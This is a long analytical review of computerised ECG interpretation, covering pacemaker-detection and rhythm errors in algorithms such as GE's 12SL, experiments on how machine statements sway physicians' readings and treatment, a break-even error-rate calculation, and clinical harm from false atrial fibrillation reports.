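Pacemaker pulses were once easy to see on an ECG. In older unipolar pacing, the current ran from the tip of the wire in the heart to the pacemaker's metal case under the skin of the chest. This could produce a spike of several hundred millivolts at the skin, lasting a couple of milliseconds, according to Analog Devices' *Detecting and Distinguishing Cardiac Pacing Artifacts*, which also promotes the company's own detection chip. Most pacemakers now use bipolar pacing, in which the current returns to a ring very close to the tip. With bipolar pacing, the average pulse at the skin is about 1 millivolt high and lasts half a millisecond, and the smallest are a few hundred microvolts high and last 25 microseconds. Ordinary sampling can miss pulses this short, and GE says it samples them much faster because of the change to bipolar pacing.

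ECGs from patients with pacemakers have also become harder to interpret. Many pacemakers pace both the right atrium and the right ventricle, and some pace both ventricles. Pulses to the two ventricles can coincide and look like one, and the wire to the left ventricle may be oriented so that the monitored leads barely register its pulses.

*Computer often fails to diagnose atrial fibrillation in ventricular paced rhythm*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, gives the 2005 audit's breakdown of errors. The program missed all pacemaker activity in 35 of the 343 tracings (10.2%). It recognised only 73 of 260 cases of dual-chamber pacing and usually described the rest as simple ventricular pacing, which Poon and colleagues considered a relatively minor mistake. The most common failure, in 138 tracings, was leaving out an evident underlying rhythm such as sinus rhythm or atrial fibrillation.

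The 75.2% error rate includes both trivial and serious errors. A busy reviewer might reasonably leave "ventricular pacing" alone when the atrium is also paced, so physicians may change far fewer than 75% of pacemaker statements in ordinary work. Unnoticed atrial fibrillation is more serious, because it carries the same risk of clots in a patient with a pacemaker as in anyone else.

Pacing also removes one of the best clues to atrial fibrillation, the uneven heartbeat. A pacemaker driving the ventricles makes the beats regular, so the reader has to notice the missing P waves instead. The blog describes an elderly man with a massive stroke whose ECG the computer had labelled as atrial and ventricular pacing. The tracing had no atrial pacing spikes and, in the author's reading, showed atrial fibrillation. On an earlier ECG, the computer had made the same mistake and the overreading physician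 had confirmed it. On another, both had reported ventricular pacing without naming an atrial rhythm. A second specialist commented that heavy electrical noise made these tracings very hard to judge. The author blames the undiagnosed fibrillation for the stroke, which is plausible but hard to establish in a single patient.

GE was already redesigning its hardware and software for pacemaker recognition when the audit appeared, according to NewYork-Presbyterian. The 75.2% failure rate applies to the equipment of that time and should not be quoted for current machines. More sensitive detection also raises the risk of false reports of pacing. Pacemakers emit other small pulses to measure breathing or test the wires, and most exchange data with outside equipment by a magnetic signal that can interfere with detection. *Electrocardiographic Troubleshooting of Implanted Cardiac Electronic Devices*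 includes a tracing on which high-frequency noise led an ECG machine to report pacing falsely.

In their 2007 recommendations, as summarised by the HMP Global Learning Network, the American societies asked manufacturers to improve detection algorithms but advised against artificially enlarging weak pulses on the printout, because that would distort the recording.

### Atrial waves, and errors by design

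In patients without pacemakers, the main difficulty is still finding the P wave, as Jenkins described in 1983. Katoh and colleagues name P-wave recognition as a primary factor in the accuracy of the Japanese machines, and note that even experts sometimes find it difficult. In atrial fibrillation, if the atria produce fairly large ripples, a program may mistake some of them for P waves. Because these ripples fall at odd distances from the QRS complexes, the program may then report a partial block or an irregular sinus rhythm.

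Engineers can improve detection, but they also have to decide how much evidence to require before the program prints a diagnosis. *Enhanced Rhythm Analysis for Resting ECG Using Spectral and Time-domain Techniques* (Farrell, Xue and Young, 2003), the manufacturer's own account of one upgrade, shows how GE's engineers made that choice. It compares versions 18 and 20 of the 12SL program on 69,957 ECGs from four hospitals. The older version normally looked for P waves in leads II and V1, so it could mistakenly report a junctional rhythm when P waves were visible only in other leads. The newer version scores all the leads and picks the best limb lead and the best chest lead. It also tests for atrial flutter in a new way, by removing the QRS complexes, calculating how much of the remaining signal repeats at each frequency, and treating a peak between 220 and 400 cycles a minute as possible flutter.

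The program's disagreement with the physician-confirmed rhythm fell from 6.9% to 4.1%, but the improvement was uneven. In the table, "found" is the share of patients with a given rhythm whom the program identified, and "right" is the share of the program's statements that matched the confirmed report.

| Confirmed rhythm | ECGs | Found, version 18 | Found, version 20 | Right, version 18 | Right, version 20 |
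|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 62,397 | 95.7% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 5,163 | 79.7% | 89.0% | 86.1% | 91.9% |
| Ectopic atrial rhythm | 1,066 | 56.9% | 35.2% | 34.9% | 63.4% |
| Junctional and other rhythms without visible P waves | 635 | 46.3% | 63.1% | 20.9% | 38.1% |
| Atrial flutter | 576 | 51.2% | 55.0% | 42.4% | 50.7% |
| Second- or third-degree block | 120 | 56.8% | 49.1% | 9.5% | 18.1% |

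The new version reported fewer ectopic atrial rhythms and fewer blocks. Farrell and colleagues write that this was in line with their design decisions, since users had complained that the old version reported these conditions too readily. For ectopic atrial rhythm, the percentages imply about 230 more misses and about 900 fewer false alarms. For blocks, they imply about nine more misses, which could be due to chance, and more than 300 fewer false alarms. Most of the old version's reports of block were wrong, so a reviewer would welcome the change. However, the new version still missed about half of the blocks, a category that includes complete heart block, which may require a pacemaker.

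Three American hospitals edited a smaller percentage of reports in the 30 days after installing version 19, which already had the new rhythm analysis, than in the 30 days before. This is consistent with a better program, but editing could also fall without making patients safer if the program produced fewer false alarms and missed more heart blocks, because a missed block leaves no text that looks wrong to the physician.

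Farrell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this test's reference, which is that the confirmed reports began as statements by earlier versions of the same program. Physicians may have been influenced by that text, or may not have bothered to correct statements that seemed marginal. If they left an old mistake in place, a new version would be marked right for repeating it and wrong for correcting it. The test also excluded tracings whose confirmed rhythm was fully paced, so the fall to 4.1% does not cover the group that did worst in Poon and colleagues' audit.

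Sometimes a program measures something correctly but omits the diagnosis that follows from it. Garg and Lehmann described this for the QT interval in a widely used program. A long QT interval can precede a dangerous ventricular rhythm, and many drugs lengthen it. *How to measure a QT interval* also warns that some automatic reporting systems do not report a prolonged QT, and advises physicians to measure the interval by hand. Designers may suppress the statement because the QT interval includes the QRS complex, so slow conduction through the ventricles lengthens it even if the heart recovers normally after each beat. A physician who reads only the diagnostic text will not know that the program measured a long interval, but an overread can catch the omission if the reader also checks the measurements on the printout.

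### A recent audit

More recent error rates can look much higher. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, recorded ECGs from 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints in Poland, all on one machine model, the Cardioexpress SL12. Specially trained medical students read the tracings first. Two cardiologists then checked those readings independently, without seeing the machine's interpretation, and settled differences by consensus. About 39% of the machine's interpretations were wrong. The error rate was 31.7% in patients under 60 and 46.4% in older patients.

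The paper's numbers do not fully agree. It reports 319 correct and 208 incorrect interpretations, a total of 527, which is one more than the number of patients. The breakdown by type of error covers only 193 of the 208 incorrect interpretations. The abstract lists falsely reported arrhythmias at 28%, but the results list 41 out of 193, or 21.2%. None of these discrepancies would bring the overall error rate near 10%.

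How each study defined an error explains more of the difference. Kraik and colleagues counted false and missed findings of many kinds, including changes in the T wave, a slow or fast heart rate, single extra beats, low voltages and the heart's electrical axis. The largest group was missed signs of poor blood supply, with 43 tracings. Rhythm errors were a minority. The machine reported 41 arrhythmias that were absent and missed 33 that were present. If no tracing had both errors, that is 74 of 526 patients, or 14%, which is close to the older audits even though the categories differ.

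The individual errors resemble those in the older literature. The machine described an 85-year-old man's dual-chamber pacing as atrial flutter with a conduction defect. It reported a 70-year-old woman's atrial fibrillation, which had coarse ripples, as sinus rhythm with two kinds of partial block, the mistake Katoh and colleagues had described. Only five errors involved pacing, and in one of these the machine missed ventricular pacing although the spikes were visible on the tracing. The study covers a single algorithm and received ethics approval in 2017, so it is recent evidence about a machine in clinical use but does not measure the best software available in 2025.

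### Why the rates cannot be lined up

The published error rates run from 2.2% in the Japanese check-ups to 39% in the Polish study, but much of the spread could come from the patients rather than the programs. If a program made errors in 5.0% of sinus tracings and 46.5% of all others, as Shah and Rubin's did, its overall error rate would be 5.8% in a screening centre where 2% of people have a non-sinus rhythm and 21.6% in a cardiac ward where 40% do.

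The denominator also varies. In Poon and colleagues' audit, the program falsely reported atrial fibrillation in 1.1% of the patients who did not have it, and about 15% of its reports of atrial fibrillation were false. Both percentages count the same 41 or so tracings. In Swedish primary care, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* starts from the machine's positive statements and reports that 7% of those for atrial fibrillation and 34% of those for flutter were wrong. That design cannot detect cases the machine missed. Kraik and colleagues mostly express each type of error as a share of the misread tracings. In their discussion, however, they treat the 22.3% for missed signs of poor blood supply as the share of patients with such signs whom the machine missed. To calculate that share, they would have needed the total number of patients with those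 signs.

The studies also differ in whether the reference readers saw the machine's text. Kraik and colleagues hid it, while the cardiologists in Poon and colleagues' study revised the computer's statements, as they would in ordinary practice. If readers tend to accept what is printed, a study that shows them the text will find fewer errors in the same program. Readers may also apply different criteria from the program without either being clearly wrong. Landelius and Nordgren's *Evaluation of a Computer Programme for Interpretation of 12-lead Electrocardiograms* (1979) found that experienced readers essentially agreed with a Belgian program on 83.5% of 493 ECGs, and attributed some of the clinically important disagreements to differences in criteria.

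For the same reasons, the figures of 83.5% from 1979 and 88.0% from 2007 do not show how much programs improved between those years. A fair measure of progress requires running two versions of a program on the same tracings, as in GE's test. Even then, the result applies only to those versions. GE Healthcare warns that its 2019 guide applies only to version 23 of 12SL, not to earlier versions.

An international standard partly solved this for a time. According to De Bie and colleagues, the 2003 performance standard for electrocardiographs included the CSE group's proposed method for testing rhythm interpretation. Its 2011 replacement dropped the specific methods and named no test database. It specifies at least 1,500 ECGs with sinus rhythm and 100 with atrial fibrillation, but is vague about how many are needed for other rhythms. De Bie and colleagues judged even the specified numbers too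 small to tell current programs apart, since all seven agreed on most of the tracings. They called for a large open collection of annotated ECGs on which anyone could compare programs.

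## Experiments on how machine statements sway readers

A wrong machine statement does no harm if the reader rejects it. Hospital records rarely show how a physician would have read a tracing without the statement, so researchers have physicians read ECGs with known diagnoses, with and without the machine statement, and compare the answers. Since the early 1980s, these experiments have usually found that readers do better on average with the statement. When researchers examined wrong statements separately, they found that readers often adopted them.

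### Agreeing with the machine's mistakes

In a randomised crossover study, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, 2003) gave 23 ECGs to 30 internal medicine residents (physicians in specialty training). Each resident read ECGs both with and without the computer's interpretation, and the order of the two conditions was random. Graders who did not know whether a resident had seen the computer's interpretation compared each reading with the findings cardiologists had listed for that ECG.

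| Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti's measure | Statement hidden | Statement shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all findings | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy where the computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy where the computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with the computer's wrong statements | 34.6% | 67.7% |

The residents agreed with the computer's wrong statements about twice as often when they could see them. With the statements hidden, they still made the same mistake as the computer about a third of the time, which suggests that many of these tracings would mislead people as well as computers. Seeing a wrong statement lowered the residents' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.131). The 95% confidence interval estimated from that p-value runs from a slight improvement to a loss of about 19 points.

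Agreement with wrong statements rose by 33 points, while accuracy fell by only 8. The two measures must count different things, because 67.7% and 48.3% add up to more than 100%. A resident could presumably accept a false statement about the rhythm and still correctly name another finding on the same tracing. If so, the drop in accuracy understates the effect of the false statement. The rise in agreement, however, overstates the harm, because some residents who adopted the machine's mistake would otherwise have made a different one.

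In *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995) randomised 40 practising family physicians and general internists around Minneapolis and St. Paul. All read ten ECGs, each with a short case description based on a real visit, but only half received the computer's reports. Physicians who received the reports agreed more often with the original clinical diagnosis, particularly in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it. They also agreed more often with the reports that were wrong. They spent 15 seconds less on each ECG, cutting reading time by a quarter.

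These physicians had a description of the patient, so the trial resembles a treating clinician's situation more closely than a test on bare tracings does. Wrong reports misled them despite the clinical details. The trial also shows why a physician might reasonably want the machine's text, which can include a diagnosis the physician sees too rarely to think of.

### Nine thousand readings in Brno

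A Czech experiment collected far more readings and controlled the errors directly. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation of the 12-lead Electrocardiogram*, recruited 30 fellows at University Hospital Brno, 15 in cardiology and 15 in other fields such as haematology and oncology. They were on average in their third year after qualifying, and all worked regular duties in the emergency department. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on a diagnosis for each of the 100 ECGs. Serious abnormalities were much more common than in a normal day's work. Of the tracings, 11 were normal, 23 showed life-threatening conditions, 12 showed atrial fibrillation or flutter, and 8 showed a paced rhythm.

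Each fellow read the same 100 tracings three times, four weeks apart:

- With no suggested diagnosis, the fellow wrote one from scratch.
- With one suggestion, the fellow confirmed it or wrote a replacement. The researchers had made half of these suggestions wrong on purpose.
- With four suggestions, the fellow chose among them. Exactly one was right.

Half the fellows started without suggestions and half with the single suggestion. The round with four suggestions always came last.

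Confirming or replacing a single suggestion is close to what a physician does in an overread. The cardiology fellows confirmed 89.6% of the right suggestions and 30.7% of the wrong ones, while the other fellows confirmed 87.5% and 42.3%. The cardiology fellows therefore corrected at most 69.3% of the wrong suggestions, and the others at most 57.7%. The actual rates were probably lower, since a fellow who rejected a wrong suggestion could still replace it with another wrong diagnosis.

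The fellows accepted wrong suggestions less often than Tsai's residents did. They had somewhat more training, but the errors also differed. The researchers in Brno made up their errors, which may be easier to spot than errors that the tracing makes plausible. A reader who sees a wrong suggestion on every other tracing may also grow suspicious, while a physician whose machine is right nine times out of ten has less reason to.

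Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, reanalysed the same 9,000 readings rather than running a new experiment. Their main result is that a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.20% among the cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others. The 2017 analysis indicates a smaller loss when the comparison is with readings made without any suggestion.

That analysis used a logistic regression, which estimates how each condition multiplies the odds of a correct reading (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Compared with a wrong suggestion, which seems to be the baseline because it is the only condition missing from the list, the odds were 10.87 times as high with a right suggestion, 4.43 times as high with four suggestions and 1.40 times as high with none. Dividing by 1.40 gives the effect compared with no suggestion:

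right suggestion: 10.87 / 1.40 ≈ 7.8

wrong suggestion: 1 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71

For a fellow who reads half the tracings correctly unaided, this means about 89% correct with right suggestions and about 42% with wrong ones. The loss of about 8 points is almost the same as in Tsai's experiment, but the gain is much larger. Drops of 43% and 59% fit a comparison between wrong and right suggestions far better than one between wrong suggestions and none. They measure how much a reader's result depends on the machine being right, rather than the harm done by showing the statement. The converted figures are approximate because the regression also adjusts for the fellow's confidence, which the suggestion itself affected.

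Average accuracy rose in the round with a single suggestion, even though half the suggestions were wrong. Novotny and colleagues still describe the influence as potentially dangerous. Average accuracy can mislead because it does not distinguish harmless errors from those that send a patient for an unnecessary procedure. In their study, two cardiologists graded each reading as correct, almost correct, incorrect or dangerously incorrect. On a tracing where a pacemaker drove the ventricles in time with the patient's own atrial beats, "ventricular pacing" alone counted as almost correct, "atrial pacing" as incorrect, and "pacemaker dysfunction" as dangerously incorrect, since it could lead to treatment for a fault that did not exist.

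The fellows also rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10, and to some extent they sensed when they had been misled. When cardiology fellows reached the right diagnosis, their average confidence was 8.40 after a right suggestion and 7.76 after a wrong one that they had rejected, compared with 7.47 and 7.05 for the other fellows. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy throughout, and among cardiology fellows the correlation between the two was 0.21 without suggestions and 0.12 with wrong ones. Bond and colleagues tried to predict whether a reading was correct from the reader's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A hospital therefore could not identify the misled readings by asking physicians how sure they were.

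The fellows in the experiment read the ECGs without the patient history that a treating clinician would have. There were also too few tracings of each type to analyse separately. With only eight paced rhythms among a hundred ECGs, the experiment cannot show how often readers accept wrong pacemaker statements.

### An unchanged reading and a changed treatment

All these experiments measure what physicians write about the tracing, but a machine statement can also affect what they do next. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, tested both effects using a single ECG and 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine.

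At teaching conferences, the residents heard a short case about a patient with chest pain and took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts showed only the ECG. Others added a false computer interpretation, which suggested injury or an acute infarct in the inferior wall and repeated "ACUTE MI" (acute heart attack) between rows of asterisks, according to *Article review* (2010), a summary on a medical teaching blog. The patient had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can raise the same part of the tracing as an infarct does, and a later catheterisation was normal. The residents had to classify the ECG as diagnostic of ischaemia or infarction (a poor or blocked blood supply to the heart muscle), nondiagnostic, or normal, and then choose a treatment. The correct answers were "nondiagnostic" and minimal medical treatment.

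The false text made no significant difference to how the residents classified the ECG (p = 0.62), but it did affect the treatment they recommended. Of those who saw it, 30% recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through the coronary arteries, compared with 10% of those who did not. Among the 48 residents who had read the tracing as diagnostic, the figures were 54% and 25%. Those residents may have treated the text as a second opinion that confirmed their suspicion and justified acting on it.

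The study used one ECG and one case, so the size of the effect could be peculiar to that tracing or to that emphatic layout. The comparison among the 48 is also weaker than the main one, because it selects residents by an answer they gave after seeing the handout, and its p-value of 0.048 is only just below the usual threshold. The main result still casts doubt on judging physician review by the wording of the final report. The written classifications were about the same in both groups while the treatment plans differed, so an audit of the readings alone would have found no effect. Southern and Arnsten likewise conclude that studies examining only readings will underestimate the effect of a wrong statement.

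### What readers gain

Experimental evidence also supports showing the machine statement to physicians, including experienced readers. Milliken, Pipberger and colleagues (1983), in *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation*, tested nine experienced readers on ECGs from 180 patients, with reference diagnoses that did not depend on the ECG. The readers were right in 54% of cases on their own and in 62% after they saw the report from Pipberger's Bayesian program. The program alone was right in 76%.

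The readers gained 8 points but could have gained 22 by copying the machine. The main problem in this experiment was that they trusted it too little, not automation bias, and telling them to be more sceptical would have made their readings worse. However, the program's developers took part in the study, and the 76% may not extend to arrhythmias because evidence independent of the ECG is seldom available for rhythm diagnoses.

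In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), 22 cardiologists each read 80 ECGs. The ECGs formed 40 clinically matched pairs, and one ECG in each pair came with the computer's interpretation. Using pairs avoided the risk that a reader would recognise a tracing from an earlier round, but the comparison depends on the two ECGs in each pair being equally hard to read. With the computer's interpretation, the cardiologists took 28% less time and agreed significantly better with an expert benchmark, without making more false-positive diagnoses.

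The benefit was greatest on ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses, where a machine statement is also least likely to need correcting. The reported averages combine right and wrong statements, so they don't rule out that the cardiologists accepted the computer's errors on a few difficult rhythms while improving on everything else.

In a small German experiment, physicians did not always follow a computer's written ECG diagnosis, even though it was correct every time. Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me*, had 23 physicians at University Hospital Würzburg read nine ECGs: three with no help, three with the relevant segments marked, and three with a written diagnosis in the style of the hospital's own ECG machine. The researchers had told the physicians that the algorithm was "very good but not perfect". Average accuracy was 56% without help, 66% with the markings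 and 80% with the written diagnosis. Only the difference between no help and the written diagnosis was statistically significant.

Grundgeiger and colleagues also tracked the physicians' eyes. The physicians spent 31% of their viewing time on the diagnostically important parts of the tracing with no help, and 32% with a written diagnosis. The text made them more accurate without making them look longer at the evidence for it. Because no suggestion was wrong, the experiment could not show whether physicians checked the suggestions efficiently or took them on trust. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and did not fully balance the order of its three conditions. Newer randomised work on wrong advice has partly moved away from ECGs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, for example, is a 2025 trial in Pakistan of erroneous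 recommendations from language models.

### The study with 892 participants

*Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest estimate of benefit. The 892 participants included 259 residents, 137 medical students, 123 cardiology fellows, 82 nurses and 44 primary care physicians. They read 30 ECGs with a short clinical statement for each, then read the same 30 again, in random order, with the computer's report added. Accuracy rose by 15.1 percentage points, and the time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Every professional group improved, with gains ranging from 10.9 points among the cardiology fellows to 19.9 among the students. Confidence rose by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2.

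Everyone read each ECG and its clinical statement first without the report and then with it, so the design cannot separate the effect of the report from the effect of practice. Some participants would remember the tracing, and many would be quicker the second time even without help, which makes the time saving especially doubtful. Hillson's trial compared separate groups of physicians, so nobody read a tracing twice, and it found a saving of 15 seconds. Novotny's team addressed the practice problem by having half the fellows start with suggestions and half without. A third group that read the 30 ECGs twice without any report would have shown how much of the 15.1 points came from repetition.

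The abstract also omits how many of the 30 reports were wrong and gives no separate result for those. Without that number, readers cannot apply the 15.1-point gain to a hospital whose machine has a known error rate. In Tsai's experiment, correct statements alone raised accuracy by 15.0 points, and wrong ones reduced the overall gain to 6.5. An average gain of 15.1 points would therefore be surprising if many of the reports were wrong, unless repetition raised accuracy considerably or these participants gained more from correct reports than Tsai's residents did.

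The manufacturer, GE HealthCare, had a large part in the work. It employed four of the 21 authors and had given research funding to Kashou, who founded an ECG teaching company. According to Pedersen's *Computerized ECG interpretation software*, on the Mayo Clinic's site, one of the four, Ian Rowlandson, is a chief scientist at GE HealthCare, which also supplies the clinic's ECG technology. Kashou and several other authors worked at the clinic. Although these ties don't make the result false, they are a reason to repeat the experiment with a balanced order and a published list of which statements were wrong.

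GE HealthCare has used the study in its marketing. Its *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?* quotes Kashou as saying that the computer "greatly aided in the primary rhythm analysis" and in recognising major heart attacks. In *The future of algorithms for ECG interpretation*, Chandra, writing as a medical director at the company, calls the study the first of its kind, although Milliken and colleagues had tested experienced readers before and after they saw a computer report forty years earlier. Chandra also suggests that clinicians who understand both the ECG and the software could reconcile discrepancies "without the need for a second opinion". The study did not test this, since it compared readers with and without a report and had no second reader.

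Even if half of the gain came from practice, participants would still have improved by 7 or 8 points, close to the 8 points in Milliken's study and the 6.5 in Tsai's. Most of these readers were not cardiologists, and a non-cardiologist may be the only reader available in an emergency department at night. Hiding the machine statement from such readers would probably increase total errors.

### Expertise

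Readers with less expertise gain more from correct machine statements and seem to lose more from wrong ones. In the Brno study, cardiology fellows outperformed fellows from other fields, such as oncology, both with and without suggestions, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the suggestions were correct (p = 0.801). When the suggestions were wrong, the cardiology fellows again did better, and the other fellows accepted more of the wrong suggestions.

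That last difference is large, but with only 15 fellows in each group, it could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bond and colleagues nevertheless conclude that automation bias affects less expert physicians more. They are probably right, since someone who cannot read the tracing has little basis for questioning the printed text. Extra time in training made little difference in the experiment. Each additional month multiplied the odds of a correct reading by 1.01, which raises the odds by about 13% over a year.

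The cardiology fellows, who had more experience, were more confident than their colleagues even in readings that the graders judged dangerously incorrect. In an emergency department, others may find it harder to challenge a fellow's confident wrong reading than a junior colleague's hesitant one.

The gap between experienced and inexperienced readers was larger in a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped,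 but even this group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The percentages do not apply to ECGs because reading a mammogram is a different skill, but the initial run of correct suggestions is closer to ordinary ECG work than the even mix of right and wrong in Brno.

These experiments cover the overreading cardiologist least, although the guidelines rely heavily on that reader above all others. Milliken and Brailer both tested experienced readers but reported no separate results for wrong machine statements. The experiments that isolated wrong statements used residents, fellows and primary care physicians. Novotny and colleagues wanted to repeat theirs with senior physicians but could not spare the staff. Cardiologists can be misled too. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), which tested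 a neural-network reader, six cardiologists corrected 317 of their decisions after seeing the program's output but also changed 100 right decisions to wrong ones. No experiment described here gives a figure for how often a rule-based rhythm statement misleads a cardiologist at the end of a long queue.

### The break-even error rate

Since right statements help and wrong ones harm, there must be some error rate at which the two effects cancel. Let G be the gain in accuracy when the statement is right, L the loss when it is wrong, and e the share of statements that are wrong. Showing the statement changes average accuracy by

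(1 − e) × G − e × L

which is zero when

e = G / (G + L)

In Tsai's experiment, correct machine readings raised residents' accuracy by G = 68.1 − 53.1 = 15.0 points, and wrong ones lowered it by L = 56.7 − 48.3 = 8.4 points. The break-even error rate is therefore 15.0 / 23.4, or about 64%, so a machine could be wrong more often than right and still slightly improve the accuracy of residents like these. The Brno experiment supports this result, since half the suggestions there were wrong and average accuracy still rose. The odds ratios from Brno imply a higher break-even rate, about 82% for a fellow who is right half the time unaided.

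The calculation depends heavily on L, which Tsai's experiment measured poorly. If the true loss were 19 points, near the upper end of what the data allow, the break-even would be about 44%. If every additional agreement with a wrong statement counts as a loss, L is 67.7 − 34.6 = 33.1 points, and the break-even falls to 15.0 / 48.1, or about 31%. The true loss is probably less than 33.1 points, for the reason given earlier, but more than 8.4.

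The next table applies both values to error rates from the hospital audits. The last two columns give the expected change in accuracy, in percentage points, from showing residents the statement.

| Tracings | Statements wrong | Change if L = 8.4 | Change if L = 33.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pacemakers, Poon and colleagues | 7.8% | +13.2 | +11.2 |
| All, Poon and colleagues | 13.1% | +11.9 | +8.7 |
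| All, Kraik and colleagues | 39% | +5.9 | −3.8 |
| Rhythms other than sinus, Shah and Rubin | 46.5% | +4.1 | −7.4 |
| With pacemakers, Poon and colleagues | 75.2% | −2.6 | −21.2 |

By either measure of loss, the machine statement improves accuracy for the hospital as a whole but reduces it for patients with pacemakers. For other abnormal rhythms, whether it helps depends on which measure is closer to the truth. Suppose residents read 1,000 tracings like those at NewYork-Presbyterian, each with one finding to get right. With the smaller loss, the statement produces about 121 more correct readings among the 920 patients without pacemakers and about 2 fewer among the 80 with them. With the larger loss, the figures are about 103 more and 17 fewer. Reporting only the total would correctly show that the statement improved accuracy, but it would hide the harm to patients with pacemakers because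 there are so few of them.

These figures apply G and L from one group of residents to every kind of tracing, which is surely too simple. Hillson's trial suggests that a right statement may help more with an uncommon diagnosis, because the reader might not have thought of it. That would raise the break-even for the rhythms that programs read badly. Many of the pacemaker errors were also minor. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out findings that the program fails to mention. Tsai's table implies that there were some, or at least findings outside the two groups, because accuracy with the text hidden was above 50% both where the computer was right and where it was wrong, yet only 48.9% overall. A reader who stops looking after the last printed line could miss such findings, and L does not include this loss.

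A reader needs to know the error rate for the particular statement on the page. When version 20 of GE's program printed "atrial fibrillation", the confirmed report differed about 8% of the time, well below every break-even calculated here. When it printed a second- or third-degree block, the confirmed report differed about 82% of the time, above Tsai's 64% and close to the figure from Brno. Both statements appear in the same type on the same printout, and a physician who has learned from hundreds of correct sinus rhythm statements that the program is usually right has learned little about how much to trust a report of heart block.

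Counting readings also assumes that every error matters equally. If each reading spoiled by a wrong statement does k times as much damage as each reading rescued by a right one does good, the break-even becomes

e = G / (G + k × L)

With Tsai's figures it drops to about 26% for k = 5 and 15% for k = 10. At k = 12 it is about 13%, the overall error rate in Poon and colleagues' audit, so the average benefit would be gone. Nobody has measured k, and it must vary between statements. Missing an extra beat seldom matters, but a false report of atrial fibrillation can put a patient on anticoagulants, and a false report of a heart attack can lead to catheterisation.

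## Machine errors that reached patients

Researchers have traced the effects of false atrial fibrillation reports on patients' treatment further than those of any other machine error. A physician who believes such a report may prescribe anticoagulants, which expose the patient to a risk of bleeding with no benefit to justify it. In most studies of these errors, researchers search a hospital's or region's files for ECGs on which the program printed "atrial fibrillation", have specialists reread them, and then review the medical records of the patients for whom the program was wrong.

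### From the printout to the prescription

*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) examined 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 hospital patients, all of which a computer program had interpreted as atrial fibrillation. The program was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), which came from 382 patients (35%). The share of patients is higher than the share of ECGs, probably because hospitals repeatedly record people who do have atrial fibrillation, so relatively few people account for many of the correct readings.

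The physician who had ordered the ECG failed to correct the error in 92 of the 382 patients:

correction rate = 1 − 92/382 = 76%

As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and rhythm-control drugs, and 90 had unnecessary tests. In 43 patients, the false statement led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. Later physicians would find that diagnosis hard to disprove with a normal ECG, because paroxysmal fibrillation is absent much of the time.

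Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, repeated the exercise using the files of all 31 primary care centres in Region Kronoberg, in southern Sweden, for the first half of 2016. The Glasgow program had reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 of 13,011 patients, and the specialists judged 89 of these reports wrong. In about half of the 89, extra beats had made a sinus rhythm irregular. Six patients had a partial block between the atria and ventricles, and one had ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the ventricles that can be fatal.

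Few of these patients had symptoms that suggested an arrhythmia. About half had come for a scheduled check of a condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes, and only 3% had come because of palpitations. In many cases, the printout may have been the physician's only reason to consider atrial fibrillation.

The patients' records contained the physician's reading in 77 of the 89 cases. The physician had corrected the machine's error in 41 of these and accepted it in 36, a correction rate of 53%. The rate for all 89 cases could be from 46% to 60%, depending on how many of the other 12 errors the physicians corrected.

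Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of the false diagnosis. One patient received a beta-blocker and one received digoxin, both of which slow the heart. Physicians sent ten patients to an emergency department and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure to restore normal rhythm. Lindow and colleagues counted a treatment or referral only if the patient had no other reason for it.

None of the 12 had a major bleed, but the group is too small to reveal much about the danger. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients treated for a year. If all 12 had taken the drugs for a full year, the expected number of major bleeds would be only 0.35 to 0.52, and the chance of none would be 60% to 70%.

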